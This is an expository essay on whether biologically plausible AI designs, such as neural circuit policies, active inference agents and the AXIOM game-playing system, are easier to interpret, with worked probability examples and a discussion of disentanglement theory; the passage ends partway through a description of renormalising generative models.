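# Whether biological plausibility makes AI systems more interpretable

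## What it would mean for a brain-like system to be interpretable

Biological plausibility is the degree to which an AI system's units, wiring, learning rule or overall organisation match what neuroscientists know or theorise about nervous systems. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out how a system produces its outputs, well enough to predict or correct it. Several research groups hold that modelling an AI system on a brain will make it interpretable. Some go further and claim explainability by design, meaning that the way the system is built makes it interpretable without later analysis.

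One example is a small controller for steering a car, which Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues described in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). It has 19 control neurons, and 253 synapses (weighted connections) link 32 input features to the steering output, according to *Neural circuit policies*, a summary by Radu Grosu, one of the controller's designers. The design borrows from the nervous systems of tiny animals such as threadworms, and MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* presents it as a system that people need not treat as a black box. Hasani went further in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified." ISTA's *New deep learning models*, an announcement from the Austrian institute where part of the team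 worked, presents the principles of biological computation more generally as a resource for building interpretable AI.

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the threadworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still cannot fully explain how the worm behaves. Copying an animal that is only partly understood is therefore probably not enough to make a machine transparent. It might still help, because engineers choose which features to copy, but somebody then has to show which of those features make the machine easier to understand.

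### Four ways of being like a brain

A designer can borrow a brain's units, its wiring, its learning rule, or a theory of what the brain as a whole is for, using any one without the others.

The most literal way for a system to be brain-like is in its units. Real neurons send brief spikes, and a given neuron typically either excites its targets or inhibits them, a regularity called Dale's principle. The standard artificial unit has neither property and simply applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Etter (2025) reports in *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning, that networks obeying Dale's principle can train as efficiently as ordinary ones, so long as the inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals. Obeying the principle might make a network slightly easier to interpret, since each unit then either excites all its targets or inhibits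 them all, but it doesn't reveal what the unit responds to.

The second thing to copy from the brain is its wiring, which has a discouraging record on interpretability. Convolutional networks, the image-recognition systems that drove much of deep learning's early success, took their layered arrangement of feature detectors from the visual cortex, yet they are a standard example of a black box. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, noted in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* that deep learning took its inspiration from parts of the brain and tends to be non-transparent.

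Nobody knows what rule governs real synapses, so for now a "plausible" learning rule is one that avoids known conflicts with biology. Most deep networks learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards from the output, layer by layer, to work out how a small change to each connection would alter the final error. Etter lists the reasons to think that brains don't learn this way. The backward signals would need exactly the same connection strengths as the forward ones, but synapses generally run one way. Each layer's correction also depends on the output of the entire network, and training is a separate phase from use. Alternatives include feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections and lets the forward connections adapt to them. Whichever rule a designer picks, the result is still a large set of learned weights that someone has to interpret.

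The remaining sense concerns function. Active inference is a theory in which an agent perceives and acts by using a generative model, that is, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. The agent adjusts its beliefs and chooses its actions so as to minimise quantities called variational and expected free energy, which, roughly, penalise being surprised. A program can follow this theory without containing anything that resembles a neuron. So when Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, write that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", the brain-likeness they rely on is mainly that of a theory of brain function. Their reason is that an observer has direct access to the agent's beliefs and to how it updates them, and that the factors in the model carry explicit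 labels. (All seven authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company laboratory that works on active inference.)

These distinctions matter because "brain-like", used loosely, covers nearly everything. In a survey of neuroscience and general AI, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) present attention and pre-training in large language models as mirroring neurobiological processes. By that standard, large language models are already brain-like, and they are the systems people find hardest to interpret.

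### What counts as being able to read a system

"Interpretable" has been used about as loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and he proposed three possible meanings of transparency. Researchers still sort models by these meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three headings and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

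A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through the whole computation in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is a strong argument for small brain-inspired controllers. Lipton also notes that a large model can require little work for a single prediction, since a prediction from a huge tree follows only one path from root to leaf.

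A system is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model that uses anonymous or heavily engineered features as inputs fails this test, however simple its internal structure is. This is already a problem for the driving controller, whose 32 inputs are features that another network extracts from camera images. Even labelled parts can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

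Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats these criteria as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too generous, because a person with a calculator could work through a few dozen units and arrive at the correct steering angle without knowing what any of the intermediate numbers stood for. This is the difficulty with small networks, so it is better to keep the criteria separate.

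All three concern transparency, or how the model works. Lipton contrasts them with post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a finished model without necessarily showing its mechanism, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a decision. He concedes that the distinction is not absolute. Mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks, has features of both, since researchers analyze the network after training but are looking for its mechanism. To call a system explainable by design is to claim that it is transparent from the start. If a team must first run a long series of probing experiments to find out what its units do, the system may still turn out to be interpretable, but not because of its design.

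A case that Lipton retells from Caruana and colleagues shows why the working definition requires prediction and correction. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. Someone who can see the asthma term and knows what it stands for can remove it.

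Lipton adds that humans exhibit none of the three forms of transparency, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to make AI transparent by modeling it on the brain. People do give post-hoc explanations of their decisions, and these can be useful, but they are unlikely to reveal the algorithms by which brains work.

### Levels, mixed units and overlapping patterns

Someone can know every weight and equation in an artificial network without understanding it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems, which help describe what is missing. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices, because the total a customer owes should not depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers as decimal digits and adds them column by column, carrying when necessary. At the implementation level, gears or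 transistors perform these steps. An observer could have a complete list of the transistors without knowing that the machine adds, or know that it adds without knowing whether it works in decimal or binary.

The brain-inspired programmes start at different levels. Active inference starts at the top, with an account of what the agent is computing and why. Liquid networks, the family that includes the driving controller, copy features of the brain's implementation, using units that follow differential equations whose time constants change with the input. The owner of any neural network, brain-like or not, can know its implementation completely. People usually don't know the algorithm, which is the level between the implementation and the account of what is being computed and why.

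Mixed selectivity, the response of a single unit to several unrelated things, makes it hard to recover what a neural code represents. Suppose a cell in a monkey's frontal cortex fires when the animal sees a certain picture, and also when it is preparing to look left. An experimenter who sees only this cell fire cannot tell which of the two has happened. A second cell that fires for the picture but not for the leftward look would distinguish them, so the information is in the pattern across both cells. Researchers who study artificial networks call a unit with mixed selectivity polysemantic. Neither a brain nor an artificial network with such units can be decomposed unit by unit into parts with separate meanings.

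The other is superposition, the storage of more features than there are units, as overlapping patterns of activity. Take two units and three features, and give the features these patterns:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, the patterns for A, B and C point 120 degrees apart. The test for a feature multiplies the current activity by that feature's pattern, unit by unit, and adds the results. When A alone is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C each give −0.5. If the network sets negative results to zero, it recovers A perfectly, and the same holds for B or C alone. When A and B occur together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give only 0.5. When all three occur, the patterns cancel and every test gives 0. The scheme is therefore useful when features rarely occur together.

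Superposition produces mixed units, but units can also be mixed without it. For example, if two features are stored in two units as (1, 1) and (1, −1), each unit responds to both features, but the sum and difference of the units' activities separate the features exactly. An analyst who finds one polysemantic unit therefore does not yet know whether a simple change of basis would separate its features or whether the network represents more features than it has units.

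### The argument in two steps

The case for readable brain-like AI has the same form in each of its versions:

**Step 1.** Modelling a system on a brain gives it a certain property.

**Step 2.** People can read systems that have that property.

The property that would make a brain-like system interpretable varies by approach. Active inference offers explicit variables, liquid networks offer a small number of units with sparse wiring, and cortical models, which follow the structure or supposed algorithm of the neocortex, offer separate modules with known functions. A broader hope is that an AI that thought as people do would have concepts that people share.

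Step 1 is weaker than it looks, because brains don't generally have few units or labeled variables. A worm's brain has few neurons, and engineers can choose to build small systems, but the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. No one has found labeled variables in a cortex either. When the variables in an active inference model have names, a designer wrote them in. The theory helps by providing a place for those names, but the model is legible because the designer supplied them.

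Step 2 can fail even when the property is real. A network with few units may use each of them for several purposes. Sparse wiring makes a signal easier to trace, but tracing a signal doesn't show what it means. Modules help if their boundaries match a division of labour that a person can follow, but they may not match. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an early text on types of machine intelligence, uses "a messy ensemble of cognitive modules" to illustrate an *opaque* AI, and gives the human brain as an example of such an ensemble. People share most of their concepts with one another and can often predict a colleague's decision, but they still cannot inspect the mechanism behind it.

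Both steps could also hold even if biology is irrelevant. The models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* include decision trees of limited depth and trees that an algorithm has optimised to be as small as possible. These trees have few parts and explicit variables, and their design does not draw on neuroscience. An advocate of the brain-inspired route needs a reason to think that a brain-like design provides the property more easily, or at a level of performance that a small tree cannot reach.

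### The expectation that copying brains would make AI more opaque

In the early 2010s, some prominent writers on AI risk expected brain-inspired systems to be harder to understand than systems designed mathematically from first principles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2014, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He suggested that programmers might take a few principles from neuroscience and build a "neuromorphic" AI that was only partly biologically realistic. Bostrom thought this undesirable because it could succeed "with a less than full understanding of what is being built". Builders using the mathematical approach would be less able to succeed without understanding their system deeply. He compared the mathematical approach to working out the answers in an exam, and the neuromorphic one to copying a classmate's. *Neuromorphic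 AI*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where these ideas circulated, includes the same concern in its definition, which states that the creators need to understand the system's workings only well enough to simulate them.

According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* considers the reply that a faithful emulation of a brain might be more predictable than an alien design, because people have long experience of how human minds perform. The book answers that this familiarity would not extend to *modified* emulations, and that designers can build an AI with the aim of understanding it. The exchange shows the difference between knowing from experience what a system tends to do and knowing how it does it.

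Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has objected to building minds by imitation since at least 2008. He argued that someone who knows only that birds fly has little to build an aircraft from, and needs the concept of lift. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that intelligence can be understood in principle, but that researchers are still a long way from understanding it.

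Bostrom warned that engineers would struggle without a theory of intelligence, but they have since trained extremely capable networks without one. His warning that such engineers might not understand what they had made has held up rather well, though the networks that support it are only loosely brain-like. The leading laboratories also did not build the clean mathematical design he preferred, so the main alternatives to a liquid network or a cortical model today are large trained networks. The brain-like system could be easier to interpret than those even if Bostrom was right about the ideal design. His argument also concerns what builders must know to succeed, and it gives no reason why a sufficiently small system should be hard to inspect once built.

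Active inference is hard to place in this dispute because it claims to be both a theory of the brain and a design derived from first principles. MIRI quotes a paper in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" a complicated neural network reached its judgments. They consider decision trees and Bayesian networks much more transparent. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the probabilistic dependencies between them, and researchers commonly write the generative models of active inference as Bayesian networks.

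## Explicit generative models in active inference

Some generative models in active inference are small enough to write out in full, so anyone can check what there is to read in them. In the simplest kind, time moves in steps and the world is always in one of a fixed list of hidden states, which the agent must infer from its observations. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, derive the theory for models of this kind. The agent's "beliefs" are simply probability distributions, and its knowledge sits in a few tables, which researchers label by letter:

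- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B, the transitions, gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action.
- C, the preferences, scores the possible observations by how strongly the agent should work towards them.
- D, the initial beliefs, gives the probability of each state before any observation.
- E, the habits, favours some courses of action regardless of their consequences.

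The appendix to *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) describes how the agent uses the tables to choose an action. The agent starts from D, uses B to predict the states an action would lead to, uses A to predict what it would then observe, and scores those observations with C.

### From wet ground to a belief in rain

Suppose the hidden state is either rain or dry, and D gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can see whether the ground is wet. In A, the probability of wet ground is 0.9 if the state is rain and 0.2 if the state is dry.

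The agent sees wet ground. Rain and wet ground together had a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and dry weather and wet ground had 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Wet ground therefore had a total probability of 0.41, and the new belief in rain is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

This is Bayes' rule, and an agent with two states needs nothing more. In a large model, however, the total (here 0.41) is a sum over every combination of hidden states, and there are usually too many to add up. Active inference agents instead look for the distribution Q that makes the variational free energy as small as possible:

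F = Σ Q(s) [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

Here, s is a hidden state, o is the observation, and P(o, s) is the model's probability for the two together. Da Costa and colleagues also write F as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far Q has moved from the initial beliefs, and accuracy measures how well Q accounts for the observation.

In the example, an agent that kept its belief in rain at 0.3 would have zero complexity but poor accuracy, and F would be 1.16. If it became certain that it was raining, accuracy would be high, but so would complexity, and F would be 1.31. F reaches its minimum of 0.89 at a belief of 0.66. This minimum equals −ln 0.41, the "surprise" of seeing wet ground, which is why the theory describes agents as minimising surprise.

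Da Costa and colleagues interpret these sums biologically, with the average firing rate of a population of neurons encoding the probability of a state. They present this as a hypothesis about how brains might implement the theory, separate from the theory. The rain example would be just as readable if the hypothesis were false.

But the approximation affects what a person can read. A common one treats the hidden variables as independent of one another. An agent that uses it can hold one belief about rain and another about a garden sprinkler, but it can't record that if one of them wet the ground, the other probably didn't.

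### From a belief in rain to a choice

The agent now goes for a walk and can either take an umbrella or leave it at home. These actions don't affect the weather, so under B they change only whether the agent has the umbrella. The agent will be encumbered in any weather if it takes the umbrella; otherwise it will be soaked if it rains and comfortable if it doesn't. C assigns 0.60 to being comfortable, 0.35 to being encumbered and 0.05 to being soaked.

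These numbers are preferences, not forecasts, although active inference writes them as probabilities. The 0.05 represents how undesirable it is to be soaked, and the agent's forecast of being soaked comes from D, A and B.

The agent scores each course of action π by its expected free energy. For a single step:

G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o) − (expected information gain)

The first part is how poorly the agent expects the predicted observations to match its preferences. The second is how much it expects those observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. Lower values of G are better. For a longer plan, the agent adds up G over the steps.

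| | Take umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Wet ground seen (belief in rain 0.66): expected cost | 1.05 | 2.15 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.64 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| Ground not seen (belief in rain 0.30): expected cost | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.61 |
| G | 1.05 | 0.65 |

After seeing wet ground, the agent favours the umbrella. Its belief in rain is 0.66, its preference for being soaked is only 0.05, and the umbrella rules that outcome out. Most people would accept this as the agent's reason. A reader can also calculate what would have changed the choice. With these preferences, the agent switches at a belief in rain of just under 0.5, so it would have left the umbrella behind if it had not seen the ground.

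In the second case, at a belief of 0.3, taking the umbrella still has the lower expected cost, 1.05 against 1.26. The agent leaves it at home only because it gets credit for information, and walking without an umbrella is a way to find out whether it is raining. Someone who checked only the agent's beliefs and preferences would predict the wrong action.

The same total also has more than one correct breakdown. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* splits expected free energy into a penalty for non-preferred outcomes and a penalty for ambiguous observations. In the umbrella example, each state leads to one definite outcome, so the ambiguity is zero and the whole 0.65 for leaving the umbrella is a penalty for non-preferred outcomes. The 0.65 still includes the credit for information but no longer shows it separately. Anyone explaining the numbers in words has to choose between the two breakdowns,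 which sound like different reasons.

Preferences also have more than one role. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) points out that their overall scale acts as a weight on exploration. If every log-preference in the example were four times as strong, the agent that had not seen the ground would take the umbrella, even though the order of its preferences would not change.

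The last component, E, encodes the agent's habits. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to its entry in E multiplied by exp(−G). If E gives both actions equal weight, the agent that has seen wet ground takes the umbrella with probability 0.61. If E gives 0.8 to leaving it and 0.2 to taking it, the probability falls to 0.28.

Even with these complications, the small agent meets the working definition of interpretability, because a person can predict what it will do and correct it. If the neighbours run a sprinkler most mornings, someone who knows this can raise the agent's probability of wet ground in dry weather from 0.2 to 0.6. After seeing wet ground, the agent then assigns rain a probability of 0.39 and leaves the umbrella at home.

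The method quickly gets unwieldy, however. An agent with four actions that plans ten steps ahead has more than a million sequences to compare. Each comparison is as legible as the one above, but there are too many for a person to read.

### The claim that explicit models dissolve the problem

Albarracin and colleagues make the general case for models like this one. They claim that a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem" because people can access the agent's beliefs and read from the model's structure what each "explicitly labeled" factor contributes. They also say that neuroscientists already use active inference to explain behaviour in terms of underlying beliefs. They would then add higher layers to the labelled factors so that a system could report on its own reasoning.

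Their paper proposes an architecture but does not report a working system, or a test in which people tried to predict or correct an agent's decisions from its generative model. It also restricts the intended audience to users "fluent in the operation of such models". That is reasonable, but it excludes most of the patients and bank customers whose need for explanations the paper uses to motivate the work. Even a fluent user could miss the credit for information in the umbrella example, and nobody has measured how often such users make such mistakes.

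The labels contribute less to interpretability than the paper suggests, because the calculation doesn't use the word "rain". If a programmer swapped the names of the two states throughout, the agent would behave exactly as before, but an auditor would mistake each of its beliefs for the opposite. The label is accurate only if the numbers in A and B fit real rain, and someone has to check that. Da Costa and colleagues note that an agent's hidden states may or may not exist in the external world.

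"Dissolves" is therefore too strong. The access to beliefs that Albarracin and colleagues describe is real, and people debugging large neural networks would value it. But it gives only the value of each variable, and the labels give the variables' meanings only if the designer got them right.

A better argument for active inference is that it gives the agent itself a use for structured beliefs. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) points out that a single number for surprise or novelty can show that an agent is uncertain, but not what it is uncertain about. To compare the umbrella with its absence, the agent needed a distribution over the weather, because information gain is a property of that distribution. Designers who adopt the theory therefore have to build in such distributions, even if they don't care about explanation. But the theory doesn't require variables that people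 recognise. In Nuijten and de Vries's agent, neural networks learn hidden states whose coordinates "have no fixed meaning".

It is also unclear how much of the readability depends on active inference itself. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives perception and action from a single criterion, without expected free energy. A conventional decision theorist could keep A, B and D, replace C with a table of utilities, and explain the umbrella example just as well. The readability comes from the explicit probability model, which statisticians used long before anyone proposed it as a theory of the brain.

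### AXIOM, a system that learns its own model

Designers usually write models like the rain example by hand for a single task, which limits their use. The strongest attempt to overcome this limit while keeping the variables readable is probably AXIOM (Heins et al., 2025), which was built mainly at VERSES and learns to play simple video games from screen pixels. VERSES marketed it as a "digital brain", but it contains no neural network. Its resemblance to a brain lies in its use of active inference and of assumptions about objects that psychologists attribute to human infants, such as that things move smoothly unless something interferes.

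AXIOM consists of four mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters, each with its own centre and spread.

The slot mixture model finds the objects. Each pixel is a list of five numbers, three for colour and two for location, and the model assigns it to one of several "slots". Each slot has a position, a colour, a width and a height. The identity mixture model then groups the slots into types by colour and shape, so what AXIOM learns about one red ball applies to other red balls.

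The transition mixture model holds a library of simple motions, each a linear rule that maps an object's current state to its next one. Heins and colleagues give "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left" as examples. The recurrent mixture model predicts an object's next motion and the reward from features such as the nearest object's type, its distance and the player's latest action. AXIOM therefore represents a bounce as a switch in the ball's motion when the ball is close to the paddle.

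All four models start small, and AXIOM adds a cluster when a new observation fits none of the existing ones well enough. Every 500 frames it also tries merging pairs of clusters in the recurrent model, and keeps a merger if it lowers an expected free energy calculated for the predictions of reward and motion. Merging can combine several records of losing a point when the ball hit the bottom of the screen into one general rule. To act, AXIOM simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, trading off predicted reward against information about its recurrent model.

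### How well it plays

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they designed for the purpose, with single-coloured shapes and few interactions. In each of ten runs, an agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns without a model of the world, and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks.

AXIOM had a higher average total reward than BBF and DreamerV3 in six games. The margin was large in some games, such as Hunt, where AXIOM scored 206 against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied with the better rival in two games and came last in the other two, scoring −68 in Cross against DreamerV3's −27, and −49 in Drive against BBF's −37. The paper's text says that AXIOM was higher or on par in every game, but its own table doesn't support this.

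The result is still impressive for a system with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It shows that an explicit model can compete with neural networks when the environment fits the model's assumptions. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes those assumptions as discrete objects, sparse interactions and piecewise linear dynamics, "of the kind found in arcade game environments".

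Active inference's own contribution to the scores is less clear. When Heins and colleagues removed the information term from planning, AXIOM's average score rose in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. They explain that the term leads the agent into informative situations where it loses points. The term matters more when rewards are rare. Nuijten and de Vries tested their agent on four control problems with sparse rewards. Without the information terms, it failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of them, although random actions sometimes reached it. In the arcade games, the assumptions about objects probably contributed most to the scores.

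VERSES (2025) announced that AXIOM was "up to 60% better" than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster, in a benchmark that a third party, Soothsayer Analytics (2025), had validated. Two weeks later, according to headlines on MarketBeat, VERSES signed Soothsayer as the first reseller of its product Genius. Validation by a group without a commercial tie to VERSES would be better, though the tie doesn't show that this validation was wrong.

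Little has been added since. In an overview of its research, VERSES says that Gameworld 10k has a "direct, strong relevance" to ARC-AGI-3, a much harder challenge for game-playing agents, but gives no ARC-AGI-3 score. In June 2026, VERSES (2026) said that it would stop its AI research and development, citing its limited capital and the state of its products, among other reasons. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated active inference and co-wrote the Albarracin paper, resigned as its chief science officer. Any further test of AXIOM's readability will therefore have to come from outside the company, which is possible because the code is public.

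### What people can read in AXIOM

Heins and colleagues present two kinds of picture from a game called Impact. One shows an imagined future of 32 steps as coloured shapes moving across the screen. The other plots the recurrent model's clusters where they apply on the screen, in green if AXIOM predicts a reward there and red if it predicts a punishment. A red cluster sits at the bottom, where the player misses the ball, so AXIOM has learned an association that anyone who has played such a game would recognise.

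In a further experiment, the researchers changed the colours of the objects halfway through a game. AXIOM classifies objects partly by colour, so it treated the recoloured ones as new types and had to relearn how they moved. Its score dipped before recovering. The researchers could see which part of the model was responsible, so they set the identity model to use shape alone and matched the recoloured objects to their old types, which fixed the drop in score. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used what they had read from the model to predict a failure and repair it. However, they had also designed the system, the games and the colour change, which made both tasks easier.

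Other claims go beyond the evidence. Heins and colleagues say that merging clusters makes AXIOM's decision process "transparent", but they show only that the number of clusters falls during training. Fewer clusters are presumably easier to inspect, but they don't report trying to measure how much easier. AXIOM is also far from simulatable, since a person going through one parameter a second would need about three and a half days to go through the smallest version once. No one outside the team tried to predict from the pictures what AXIOM would do next.

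The readable parts also get their meaning in different ways. A slot's position is explainable by design in the full sense, because the designers fixed in advance which of its numbers are the coordinates, and AXIOM cannot learn to use them for anything else. The object types and motions are numbered clusters that AXIOM creates as it plays. A person names one of them "ball in free flight" after looking at what it does, and the map of rewards and punishments also took some analysis after training. Interpreting the clusters is much easier than interpreting a large neural network, because they are built from quantities that already have meanings. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these basic assumptions themselves and leave it to future work to have a system discover them from data.

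## Whether learned variables keep their meaning at scale

A person chose and named the weather agent's two hidden states. Statisticians call such hidden quantities latent variables. An agent that learns its own latent variables starts without names for them, and it may need many.

### What the data leave open

In the weather model, rain is state 1 and dry is state 2. Swapping the two entries in D, the two columns of A, and the matching rows and columns of B changes none of the model's predictions. For example, the total probability of wet ground is still 0.41, because the calculation adds the same two products in the other order. A program that learns the model from observations could therefore put rain in either position. With ten states, there are 3,628,800 possible orders.

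Reordering the states is only a nuisance, because it leaves each one intact. Once a person works out that state 2 corresponds to rain, they can label it "rain".

Continuous variables cause more trouble. Suppose a model draws pictures of a ball from two independent numbers, z₁ for its size and z₂ for its brightness, and each follows a standard bell curve centred on zero. Their joint density is:

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

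This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The rotated variables are also independent, with the same bell curves. If the drawing part of the model first undoes the rotation, the new model gives every picture the same probability as the old one. But a ball one unit larger than average, with average brightness, now has the values 0.71 and −0.71. Enlarging the ball changes both variables, and neither means "size". An analyst who already had size and brightness in mind could find the rotation and reverse it, but someone with only the pictures would have no reason to prefer either pair of axes.

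Tables sometimes have the same problem. Suppose a sprinkler runs on a random half of days, whatever the weather. One model could store "rain" and "sprinkler", and another "rain" and "exactly one of rain and sprinkler". The variables in the second pair are also independent of each other, with the same probabilities as those in the first. If the designer rearranges A to match, the two models make identical predictions.

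### The impossibility theorem

Researchers call a model identifiable if the data single it out among the candidates. They call a representation disentangled if each of its units tracks one factor of variation, such as size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that observations alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. Their theorem concerns two or more independent latent variables z with a joint density. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

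- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for every i and j, so changing any one of the old variables changes all of the new ones.

The variables do not have to follow a bell curve. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can convert each to the bell-curve value at the same percentile, rotate, and convert back. For example, the pair (0.84, 0.50) converts to (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, −0.71), and converts back to (0.76, 0.24).

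Suppose a method uses only pictures and recovers size and brightness perfectly. The same pictures could have come from a process whose true factors were u₁ and u₂. The method would still have produced the same variables, but each would have been a mixture of u₁ and u₂.

This doesn't prove that the method fails on real images, which may have structure that favours the right answer. Locatello and colleagues make this point too, and they also ran a large experiment on six methods based on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder infers latent variables from an image and a decoder generates an image from latent variables. Training minimises variational free energy, the same quantity that active inference uses for perception, and the six methods also encourage the latent variables to be independent. The β-VAE, for example, does this by multiplying the complexity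 term of the free energy by a constant.

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six methods at six strength settings on seven sets of images, with 50 random starts each. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score how well each model had found them. The random start and the strength setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on other images. Anyone who hopes to train a model and then interpret it would therefore need to know the factors already to tell which training run had found them.

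The methods made the learned variables independent, as intended, but only in random samples from the encoder's output. The average values, which researchers normally use as the representation, were still correlated. The study also did not find that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, so developers who select models for performance may have little reason to select for disentanglement.

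The experiment covers methods from 2018 or earlier, tested on simple images, and newer methods may do better. The theorem still applies to any method that learns from observations alone.

### Assumptions that restore the meaning

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), from the same research group, concludes that learners need explicit or implicit supervision, or inductive biases (built-in assumptions about the form of the answer).

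Explicit supervision is the simplest. Someone tells the learner the size of the ball in some of the pictures.

Built-in assumptions can work without labels. Locatello and colleagues cite a classical result that if observations are a linear mixture of independent sources that don't follow bell curves, the data identify the sources. For example, suppose two independent variables are spread evenly over a square centered at zero. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where if one coordinate is extreme, the other must be near zero. The rotated variables are therefore not independent, so a learner looking for independent variables can reject them. This guarantee generally disappears if the mixture can be nonlinear, as it is in most images.

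Implicit supervision can come from known relations between examples. Suppose the learner gets pairs of pictures and knows that only one factor differs within each pair. When the ball grows, the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ both change, so the learner can rule them out. An agent could in principle create such pairs by moving one object and nothing else, but somebody would have to make sure that only one factor had changed.

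AXIOM's fixed coordinates for each object are a built-in assumption. Minimising free energy is not enough to determine them, because the original and rotated models fit the data equally well and are equally complex.

### Neural networks in place of tables

This matters most for deep active inference, which uses neural networks instead of the tables because a table can't hold an entry for every possible camera image. A decoder replaces A, and a network that predicts the next latent state replaces B. An encoder often estimates the agent's beliefs in one pass, so the agent doesn't have to work them out afresh for each observation.

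An agent with learned variables is still partly readable. The encoder typically gives a mean and a variance for each latent variable, so a person can see how uncertain the agent is. Albarracin and colleagues complain that most machine learning systems lack such a measure. A person can also compare the information term and the preference term for each plan, and run the decoder to see what the agent expects to observe.

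A person loses the meaning of the individual entries. An entry in A is the probability of one outcome in one state, but a single weight in a decoder can affect the prediction for every state. The latent variables are also subject to the rotation problem. In an agent like Nuijten and de Vries's, a large variance in the seventh coordinate would therefore show that the agent was uncertain, but not what it was uncertain about.

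### How fast the tables grow

Keeping the tables avoids this loss, but they grow quickly as factors are added. Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, and twenty have 1,048,576. With ten possible outcomes, a full likelihood table for twenty factors has 10,485,760 entries. A person reading one entry per second would need about 121 days to finish it. The transition table would have about 1.1 trillion entries for each action.

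The usual remedy is factorisation, which stores each factor separately. If all twenty factors change independently, each needs a transition table of only four entries, or 80 in total for each action. If an outcome depends on only three of the factors, its likelihood table has 8 × 10 = 80 entries. These savings depend on assumptions about which factors don't affect each other or the outcome, and when an assumption is wrong, the small tables are easy to read but inaccurate.

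Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, add hierarchy. Their *renormalising* models borrow an idea from physics, where renormalisation replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest. For images, the procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the image into small blocks and describe each block with a few rounded numbers.
2. Group neighbouring blocks, and number each distinct combination that occurs in the training images.
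3. Treat those numbers as the data for the next level up, and group again.
4. Stop when a single group covers the whole image.

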